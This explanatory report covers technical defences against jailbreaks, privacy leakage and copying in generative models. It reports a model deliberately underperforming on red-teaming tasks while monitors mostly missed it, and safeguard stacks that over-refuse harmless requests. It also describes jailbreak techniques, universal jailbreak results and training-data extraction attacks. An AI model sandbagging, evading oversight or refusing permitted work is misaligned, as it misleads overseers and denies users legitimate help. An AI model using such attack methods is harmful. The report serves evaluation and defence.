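# Technical defences against jailbreaks, privacy leakage and copyrighted output in generative models

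## The three failures and the places where a defence can act

Generative models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that produce new text, images, audio or video after training on very large collections of existing material. Three failures have persistently troubled their developers: users get a model to give harmful help, a model's output exposes personal data, and a model's output copies a work someone else owns. Developers can act against these failures at several points, from choosing training material to closing a customer's account. The companies and people who run the model can also act at some of those points.

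### From raw text to a finished product

To build a model, developers first gather web pages, books, computer code and pictures, remove duplicates and some of the unwanted material, and put the rest into a form that a training program can process. A model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The next stage, pretraining, adjusts these weights. For a language model, the training program feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next piece, and shifts the weights slightly to give the actual next piece a higher probability. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

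The result, a base model, continues text fluently but has not been trained to answer or decline questions. It learns to do both in post-training, when developers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples) and reward answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests or answer them within safe limits.

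A finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. When a user types a prompt, the product usually puts the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached in front of it. From all this text, called the context, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one at random, with likelier ones picked more often, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. This random picking is called sampling, and because of it the same prompt can produce a proper refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth.

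The public rarely uses a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A model can therefore fail without the system failing, for example when a filter blocks a harmful answer before the user sees it. The system can also fail when the model has not, as some of the privacy cases below show.

### What goes wrong

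A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Suppose a school's homework assistant must never give finished answers, but a pupil gets them by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads out the solutions. This example is harmless, but the same weakness matters a great deal when the withheld help concerns weapons or breaking into computer networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one initiative that collected over 60,000 successful attacks from the public, all against leading models.

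An assistant can leak personal data when a customer asks it to draft a loan application. The assistant has notes from earlier chats, and its draft mentions the customer's income, which the bank needs, but also an old illness that the bank doesn't need to know about. This example comes from a test that *Privacy Collapse* (2026) uses. The test labels each personal fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task.

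The third failure is copying an existing work. A user asks for a new poem about an autumn garden, and the model returns a living author's published poem almost line for line. The user may not know it is a copy.

### Two routes for personal data

Personal data can reach a model's output by two routes, and a defence against one does not protect against the other. In the first, the data was in the training material and the model's weights have stored it, which is called memorisation. Getting the model to output the stored data exactly or almost exactly is called extraction. In the second, the data enters during use, through the chat, an attached file, a company database or the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, and the weights may contain nothing about the person.

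An assistant's memory is usually stored outside the model's weights. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes the dominant design, which places stored notes about the user, as text, in the system prompt at the start of each conversation. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96 per cent of the entries without a request from the user and that 35 per cent of the users had health information in memory.

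*HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems for AI agents, measured leakage through this route, which cleaning the training data cannot prevent. Across 729 tasks, the tested assistant disclosed 1.2 per cent of the facts it should have kept back when it had no memory, and 51 per cent when all the notes were in its context. One memory system reduced this to 35 per cent, and adding a rule that recalled a note only when the task needed it reduced it to 17 per cent. But the rule also lowered the share of facts the assistant used, out of those it should have used, from 63 to 57 per cent, compared with 97 per cent when all the notes were in its context.

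Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that research has its priorities wrong. They sort personal-data incidents into five types:

- a model repeats its training data;
- whole chat transcripts get out through a breach or through the provider's own policies;
- an AI agent passes on material from its context;
- a model infers something like a location from innocent-looking input;
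- a search agent assembles scattered public facts about one person.

Of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, they found that 48 per cent dealt with repeated training data, 44 per cent with the exposure of transcripts, and under 8 per cent with the other three types. These shares measure researchers' attention rather than harm, so they cannot show which type is worst. In one of their cases, more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became publicly searchable through a share button. In another, the Chinese developer DeepSeek left open a database with over a million lines of logs, including chat histories. The model did not output anything it should not have in either case, so even perfect training would not have reduced the leaks.

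### Why one filter cannot catch all three

Whether an answer is harmful depends on its content and on what the person wants it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans against biological threats. A health official and an attacker could ask it in exactly the same words. Such a request is dual-use, meaning it can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and the text alone often does not show which.

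Whether a disclosure violates privacy depends on whose data it is and who receives it. The standard account is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting where someone first shared it. Mireshghallah and Li list its five parameters: the sender, the person the data is about, the recipient, the type of data, and the terms under which it is shared. The sentence "she has diabetes" is appropriate in a referral letter to a specialist but violates privacy in a letter to a landlord. A filter that looks for medical terms would treat both letters the same way.

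Whether an output infringes copyright usually depends on substantial similarity, the legal judgement that one work takes enough protected expression from another to infringe. This judgement requires comparing the two works, so nobody can make it from the output alone. Even a close match does not settle whether the developer is liable. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that whether an output counts as fair use, a defence in American copyright law, can depend on how the developer assembled the training data, and that a developer's liability for what users do can depend on those users' prompts.

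A filter for dangerous content will pass a copied lullaby or a private person's home address. A filter that compares outputs with copyrighted books will pass a dangerous explanation in original wording. Each failure therefore needs its own test, and each test needs different information in addition to the text.

### Who can act, and when

Where a defence can act depends largely on where the weights are. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

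A defence can act first on the training data, which the developer controls. Leaving material out has a lasting effect because later users cannot easily restore what the model never learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples from the data can be ten times more effective against later malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. However, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a dangerous whole, and that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

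During training, the developer can also choose methods that make it harder for the weights to store individual records. Refusal training comes next. The developer of a hosted model controls both steps, except where it sells customers the right to fine-tune. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Much the same is true of edits to the weights after training. The main one is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore what unlearning removed.

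The next place a defence can act is the filter. Many filters are classifiers, separate models that label prompts or outputs as allowed or not. The host of a model runs filters on its own servers, where users cannot switch them off, while a person who runs an open-weight model at home decides whether to use one. Many businesses are in between, building products such as customer-service chatbots on another company's model. They control their own system prompt, their documents and any filters they add, but not the pretraining. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) describes this chain of actors and observes that a decision by one can change the copyright liability of another far along the chain.

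The last point where a defence can act is account monitoring, which only a host can do. Monitoring is useful because attackers try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 per cent. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A host can notice the failed attempts and close the account. This requires keeping records of what people type, which reduces their privacy. Mireshghallah and Li report that Anthropic's policy in 2025 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

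An open-weight release is also irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, but copies remain on private computers, and the developer cannot force anyone to install a corrected version. Safeguards built in before release have the best chance of lasting, and among these the choice of training data appears more durable than refusals or unlearning.

| Measure | Harmful help | Personal data | Copied works |
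|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and cleaning data | Leave out dangerous material | Remove personal details and duplicates | Leave out or license works; remove duplicates |
| Training that limits memorisation | Little use | Makes extraction harder | Makes long copies less likely |
| Refusal training | Decline dangerous requests | Decline requests for private facts | Decline requests for protected text |
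| Unlearning | Suppress a field of knowledge | Suppress one person's data | Suppress one work |
| Limits on memory and documents | Little use | Keep needless facts out of the context | Keep protected documents out of the context |
| Filters | Classify prompts and outputs | Detect and mask personal details | Compare outputs with known works |
| Monitoring of accounts | Find and stop repeated attacks | Find attempts at mass extraction | Find attempts at mass copying |

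### Defence in depth

Every measure in the table lets something through, so developers layer several of them. Engineers call this defence in depth, meaning that protection should hold even when one part fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts this approach with the search for a single extremely dependable technique, and argues for layers because no such technique exists.

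Layering defences is meant to reduce the share of attacks that get through. If two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.1). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the miss rates of all the layers, and adds that the result needs correcting where independence fails. If the two filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds no protection and 10 per cent get through rather than 1 per cent.

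Between these extremes there is an exact formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to defences against jailbreaks. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two miss rates and $\rho$ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. The share of attacks that passes both layers is

$$ab + \rho\, s_a s_b, \quad \text{where } s_a = \sqrt{a(1-a)} \text{ and } s_b = \sqrt{b(1-b)}$$

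For two layers that each let 10 per cent through, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09$\rho$. At a correlation of 0.3, 3.7 per cent gets through both layers, nearly four times the 1 per cent expected if they failed independently.

Real layers can be much more correlated than that. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested gates that check the actions of AI agents before they run, using 560 actions that a gate ought to block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 per cent of the time, but this happened 5.2 per cent of the time, which implies a correlation of a little over 0.4. One judge paired with a list of fixed text-matching rules missed 1.3 per cent, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent. Combining layers that work in different ways therefore seems to help.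 But nobody in this test was trying to get past the gates, and an attacker who knows fixed rules can write around them.

One reason safeguards miss the same attacks is that they are built on related models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different AI models become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make one strong model less useful for checking another. Another reason is that some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around an older, weakly protected model, one at a time. Excluding the one strong classifier, they found that the difficulty of the request accounted for 71 per cent of the association between safeguards.

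They then attacked the safeguards in combination. Without the strong classifier, six layers let 57.3 per cent of attacks succeed. The best of the six had let through 64.7 per cent on its own, so the other five lowered the rate by only 7.4 points. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone. Adding the classifier cut the rate to 2 per cent, but the classifier alone had already cut it to 3 per cent. A newer model would give different rates, but the experiment still shows that the number of safeguards can be a poor measure of protection when most of them barely respond to the attack.

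Each added layer can only add to over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, because a harmless request has to pass every layer. In the same experiment, the bare model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests, and the full stack refused 83. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack answered two.

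## Testing a model for jailbreaks and grading the results

Developers and outside evaluators test a model's resistance to jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means attacking the model themselves to find its failures. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people still do most of this work, and its key element is the back-and-forth between an expert and the model. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets real help from the model. This rate means little unless readers know who attacked the model, what they asked for and how success was judged.

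### Setting up the test

The tester starts by deciding which attackers the safeguards must stop and what they must be kept from getting. A teenager with a free account and a jailbreak copied from a forum calls for a different test from a trained chemist with a budget and six months to spare. When FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, compared the flagship models of four American companies in July 2026, it assumed an attacker who uses widely available techniques through a company's ordinary programming interface (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It tested five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (counted as one), explosives, and cyberattacks. The domains reflect different groups of attackers. According to the notes to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, on the podcast The Cognitive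 Revolution, people who write ransomware are not usually the people who build bombs.

FAR.AI used 360 test requests, 72 per domain, split into two equal sets. The first set contains requests for technical details that are dangerous in themselves, with no motive stated, because an attacker can always delete a motive. For example, a question about buying a gun for a massacre can be cut to a question about buying a gun, and a model that answers the shorter question has not clearly failed. A language model drafted these requests, and two outside specialists rated each one. The specialists agreed least about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones. Requests in the second set state a harmful purpose, and no specialist reviewed them.

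Before trying a jailbreak, the tester sends the model the same requests without one, because a request the model already answers doesn't need a jailbreak. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, includes this step in its jailbreak score, the "resilience gap", which is the difference between a system's safety result on ordinary test prompts and its result under publicly known attacks. A small gap is a good result only if the system did well on the ordinary prompts, since a model that answers every request has no gap.

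Who should attack a model depends on what the tester wants to learn. Staff know how the safeguards work and can report a finding directly to the engineer who will fix it, but they tend to look where they already expect trouble, and their employer wants a good result. Specialists in biology or computer security can judge whether an answer would work in practice, though few have much jailbreaking experience. Paid crowds produce varied attacks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of model tests, draws its attacks from 19 open competitions and reports 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

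Automated search takes few resources and tests every model the same way, but it finds only the attacks already in its pool. A developer can get around this by having one AI model invent attacks on another, provided the attacking model performs at its full ability. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. A tester would want to see an attacking model break a model with a known weakness before drawing conclusions from its failure to break another.

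FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They include fictional framings, false claims of authority, encodings that disguise the text, and scripted follow-up messages. Almost none of them works alone, but they can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand from the same blocks.

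### Grading the answers

A test of this size produces far more answers than people can read, so software has to grade them. The oldest method counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and as a successful jailbreak otherwise. This misses cases where the model apologises and then helps anyway. It also counts harmless answers as jailbreaks if they don't open with a refusal. For example, OpenAI now trains its models to offer whatever safe help they can, so a model asked how to make explosives may respond with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and safety advice. Filters for toxic language are no better suited to the job, because they can flag abuse that is useless to an attacker and miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded.

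Better graders are mostly language models that work from a rubric, a written list of what a harmful answer would contain. To write one for each request, FAR.AI's team collected ten answers from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and threw out those that did not comply. They extracted the key information from the rest and sorted it into topics that would help an attacker and topics that would not. Only the harmful topics count, so a safety lecture adds nothing to the rubric score. A small OpenAI model then scores each answer from 0 to 1 on compliance, relevance to what the attacker asked, and how much of the rubric's harmful content it contains. An answer counts as a success if it scores at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the rubric.

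To validate a grader, people label a sample of answers by hand and compare the grader's verdicts with those labels. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six widely used graders against two existing sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 per cent of one set and 95.2 per cent of the other. StrongReject, which first looks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, agreed on 89.5 and 93.0 per cent. Graders that relied mainly on a single prompted verdict did worse.

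Accuracy alone can hide how poorly a grader performs. JailbreakBench's grader, which asks for one overall verdict, was right on 85.5 per cent of the second set. But only 73 of the 330 answers in that set were real jailbreaks, so a grader that called every answer a failure would have scored 78 per cent. More than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's grader counted as successes were not jailbreaks, and published attack success rates include errors like these.

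Each of Mu's two sets came from a team that had also designed one of the six graders, which might have biased the comparison. JADES also led on the other team's set, which makes its lead more believable. The answers came from older models such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so the scores may not apply to the partly helpful replies of newer models.

FAR.AI's grader agreed with human labels on 89.0 per cent of 600 answers. It counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes (false positives) and missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks (false negatives). These figures slightly overstate the grader's accuracy. Agreement was 86 per cent in the first round. The team then relabelled the 84 answers on which the human and the grader had disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Because they did not relabel the 516 answers on which the two had agreed, the second round could raise agreement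 but not lower it.

FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low, because its grader misses some successful attacks. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on at least 75 per cent of the domain's 72 requests. If the grader's misses were spread evenly, an attack that always worked would score about 76 per cent and barely qualify, while one that worked nine times in ten would score 69 per cent and not qualify. In biology, where the grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks, even an attack that always worked would fall short. The misses cannot be quite so even in practice, because the same grader recognised ten universal jailbreaks for biology in an older Grok model.

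### Whether a jailbroken answer is any good

FAR.AI's grader checks whether an answer is detailed and to the point, but not whether it is correct. Red-teamers, rather than chemists or biologists, labelled the 600 examples. This gap would matter less if jailbroken models reliably gave bad answers, but researchers disagree about whether they do.

Kristina Nikolić and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) called a jailbroken model's loss of ability the "jailbreak tax". They measured it in mathematics, where answers can be checked, by training a model to refuse maths questions, jailbreaking it and grading its answers. Accuracy fell by up to 92 per cent. Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that the tax almost disappears in newer frontier models. The Cognitive Revolution reports both results, along with Gleave's conclusion that nobody should rely on the tax for safety.

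Both findings could be right. Following a prompt full of ciphers and role-play takes some ability, and a weak model may have little left for the actual problem, while a strong model has plenty. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing by the government body, supports the more worrying finding. When the Institute used universal jailbreaks to obtain forbidden information, the answers were about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards. An attacker can also try different jailbreaks and choose one that does little damage to the answer, so a large average loss in quality would be poor protection even if it persisted.

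### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI ran its 1,500 attacks in three rounds to save money. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If the attack worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests in that domain. If it again worked on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on the domain's full set of 72, where the 75 per cent threshold applied. The table counts an attack as universal if it passed in at least one domain.

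| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

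Against Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. But the two kinds of attack mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Across the two vulnerable models, the expert's attacks did well in nearly every domain where the random ones did. A developer could therefore have found most of the weaknesses with a cheap random search before release.

Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded a universal jailbreak in biology. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), wrongly says that the $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers began with biology because their voluntary commitments were concentrated there, and that the line between safe and dangerous questions is easier to draw in biology than in chemistry. Grok's history fits this explanation, since version 4.5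 blocked the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in version 4.3 but was as weak as before or weaker in the other four domains.

The dollar figures are rough. The $58 is FAR.AI's spending on its random search of Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An actual attacker needs only one, has to pay for enough trials to be sure that it works reliably, and gains little from further variations on the same idea. For Grok's cyber domain, simple division gives $24, and a calculation that accounts for these differences gives $206. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices, because it stayed the same under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried.

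Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that jailbreaks differ in severity and that nobody should take the results as a full assessment of Gemini's security. His point about severity is fair, because FAR.AI did not measure how much the answers would help a real attacker. But differences in severity do not explain why two competitors' models stopped all of the same attacks.

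FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard based on its test. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of these public techniques reliably obtains practical help in the five domains. If a model fails, its developer has left out defences that competitors already use and have described publicly, though passing does not make a model secure.

The test excludes adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence they face. FAR.AI left them out because each one has to query the live model repeatedly, which would have been prohibitively expensive across thousands of attacks and hundreds of requests. This is a large omission, because defences that pass fixed tests often fail against adaptive attacks.

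### What finding nothing proves

A clean result does put a limit on how common successful attacks can be. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 attacks at random from a large pool and all of them fail. If a share $p$ of the pool worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

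$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

After a test in which no attack succeeded, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the attacks in the pool work. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of tries. FAR.AI used this rule to estimate that a search would cost $14,000 for Claude and GPT if successful attacks were as common as the limit allows.

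An upper limit of 0.3 per cent still allows for up to 300,000 successful attacks in a pool of 100 million. The limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those tested. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 1.8 per cent of random attacks made from the same building blocks. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every successful attack. FAR.AI's hand-labelled sample included 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, but none was a real jailbreak, so the grader's miss rate for those companies' models is unknown.

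A clean test result can miss major weaknesses, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within weeks of the test, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cited a universal jailbreak that had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks.

### Counting hours of expert work

If skilled attackers eventually succeed, the useful measure of a safeguard is how long it delays them. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, and it records how much expert time each one took. In its best-known comparison, which covered two models released six months apart, experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and just over seven hours in the newer one, about 40 times as long.

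That is a real improvement, but the comparison covers only two models. The attackers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, and the seven hours inventing a new one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they have learned from earlier attempts, and the Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

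The same talk shows that a model's best result is a poor guide to how well it resists attack on other topics, or how well other models do. One model held out for about five hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Among the latest models from different companies, some held out for 30 minutes and others for five hours. General ability explained little of this difference. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attack. The Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company put into its defences.

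These figures cover models released up to October 2025. By the summer of 2026, The Cognitive Revolution estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Open-weight models could still be broken within hours. In its *Security Stress Test* (2026) of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI found that attackers with little skill succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of attempts in every domain, and that a public jailbreak written for the previous version worked unchanged.

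### Reporting results that others can compare

Different testers report their results in hours, dollars or percentages, which cannot be converted into one another. In November 2026, Gray Swan put the chance that a single attempt would obtain help with chemical weapons at 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google one. These rates do not show how well FAR.AI's attacks would work against either model, or how long a British government expert would need to jailbreak it.

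*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes a shared format for such results. Developers would report results on common benchmarks for each type of biological risk, and would state how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have. They would do this for each major way they offer the model, because safeguards may differ between customers. Requirements would become stricter as models become more useful for biological misuse, and developers would explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. Vetted scientists could get access with fewer restrictions, under closer oversight.

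GovAI also wants developers to publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests. FAR.AI's ranking omits this rate, so a model at the top may still block harmless requests. Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that withstood every attack, how sake is fermented. The system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer index on 1 December that scores models on refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, and on answering harmless ones.

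GovAI concedes that current tests mostly examine the model and its immediate safeguards, and provide much less evidence about access controls or account monitoring. A model that can be jailbroken after 50 attempts may be adequately protected if the host closes the attacker's account after ten. To find out, a tester has to attack the whole service under realistic conditions, including the risk of a ban.

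### Telling the developer

Reporting a jailbreak is harder for outsiders than for red-teamers who work for the developer, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the obstacles partly from their own experience. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only large developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

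Google has defended its policy by saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it points users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not a method of attack. They also dispute that repairs must be slow, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

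Companies that accept reports of jailbreaks often require researchers to keep their findings secret. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws that the company has already fixed. Some secrecy is necessary, because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. A permanent ban goes well beyond that and may prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. It also makes the public record a poor guide to how often safeguards fail.

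Developers decide for themselves how serious a report is, usually by criteria they do not publish. According to Gleave, one company treated a universal jailbreak as a top priority, while another, shown the same kind of output, said it was not on the roadmap. Both companies have reasons to play down a finding, because an acknowledged jailbreak is bad publicity and a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues.

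Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports year-round, publish their severity criteria, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Anthropic already does something close to this for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing, and inform other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports.

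For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer at once. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. Gleave's organisation tests models for several of these developers and would probably have a part in any such system, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the software precedent is strong. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT process, which developers are free to ignore.

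## Measuring what a model has memorised

Testers can check whether a model has memorised a text by comparing its output with the original, which requires less judgement than grading a jailbreak. The result still depends on how long a match must be, how many tries the model gets and how much of the original the prompt reveals. A tester who sets these poorly can report that a model has stored more than a third of a novel even though none of its answers copied more than 17 words in a row from the requested passage.

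### Why models memorise

During pretraining, a model can learn to predict much of its training text from general patterns. A model that has seen many recipes can predict that "oven" follows "preheat the" in a recipe it has never seen. But a phone number or a serial number follows no pattern, so training can make it more probable only by storing it in the weights. Each repetition pushes the weights further in the same direction, so a model memorises a novel that thousands of websites quote much more strongly than a forum post that appears once. Larger models can also store more of these details.

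Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured memorisation in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023). In one family of open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of test passages the model could reproduce by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the number of times a passage appeared in the training data and with the length of the prompt. The team deliberately chose many repeated passages for the test, so the shares for ordinary text would be much lower.

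In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover memorised training text from a model. They generated 600,000 samples with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 that looked memorised, for example because they were far more predictable to GPT-2 than to a simple compression program. Of these, 604 contained memorised text, including 46 that named private individuals or other people who were not in the news and 32 that contained contact details. Some of the recovered strings appeared in only one training document, though often many times within it.

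Training a chatbot to answer prompts instead of continuing them can hide memorised text without removing it, which is why chatbots at first seemed safer. Milad Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, using an attack that made ChatGPT stop responding conversationally. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, and nearly 17 per cent of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information.

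### The standard extraction test

The usual test takes 100 tokens of known training text, where a token is a word or part of one. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens and counts an extraction if the model produces the next 50 exactly (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*). Fifty tokens are about 38 English words.

Requiring a match of 50 tokens guards against coincidence. Suppose a model that had never seen a passage could still guess each token correctly half the time, a generous assumption for original prose. Its chance of getting 50 in a row would be 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, compared with one in 32 for five tokens.

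In its simplest form, the test takes the most likely token at every step, so it gives one yes-or-no answer per passage. That answer can be a very poor guide to what users will see. For example, a model might give the correct token a probability of 100 per cent at 49 places in a 50-token passage, but at the remaining place give the correct token 40 per cent and a wrong one 45 per cent. The test always picks the wrong token there and records no extraction, but a chatbot that uses sampling would reproduce the whole passage four times in ten.

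Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They calculate the probability that the model produces the exact continuation in one try, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and then work out how likely it is to appear over many tries. If the probability in one try is $p$, the chance of at least one appearance in $n$ independent tries is

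$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A passage with a probability of 0.1 per cent per try therefore has a probability of $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63 per cent, of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries. A tester would need about 3,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A probability of 0.1 per cent can still reflect a good memory, because a model that gets each of 50 tokens right 87 per cent of the time would reproduce the whole passage at almost exactly that rate. It is also about a trillion times the chance of guessing correctly in the coin-flip example.

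The number of tries matters because a popular chatbot answers a huge number of prompts. A passage that one user would never see may appear regularly across the whole service if enough people send prompts that lead to it.

With an open-weight model, the tester can read these probabilities by running the passage through the model once. Providers of hosted models usually hide them, so an outsider has to sample repeatedly and pay for each answer. The developer of a hosted model can see the probabilities and could run the single-pass test on any passage in its training data.

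### Planted strings and personal data

A 50-token match is a poor test of memorisation for personal data. A phone number is only a few tokens long, and a model that produces a plausible number for a named person may have generated it by chance. Testers need to know how often the model would give a correct answer without having memorised it.

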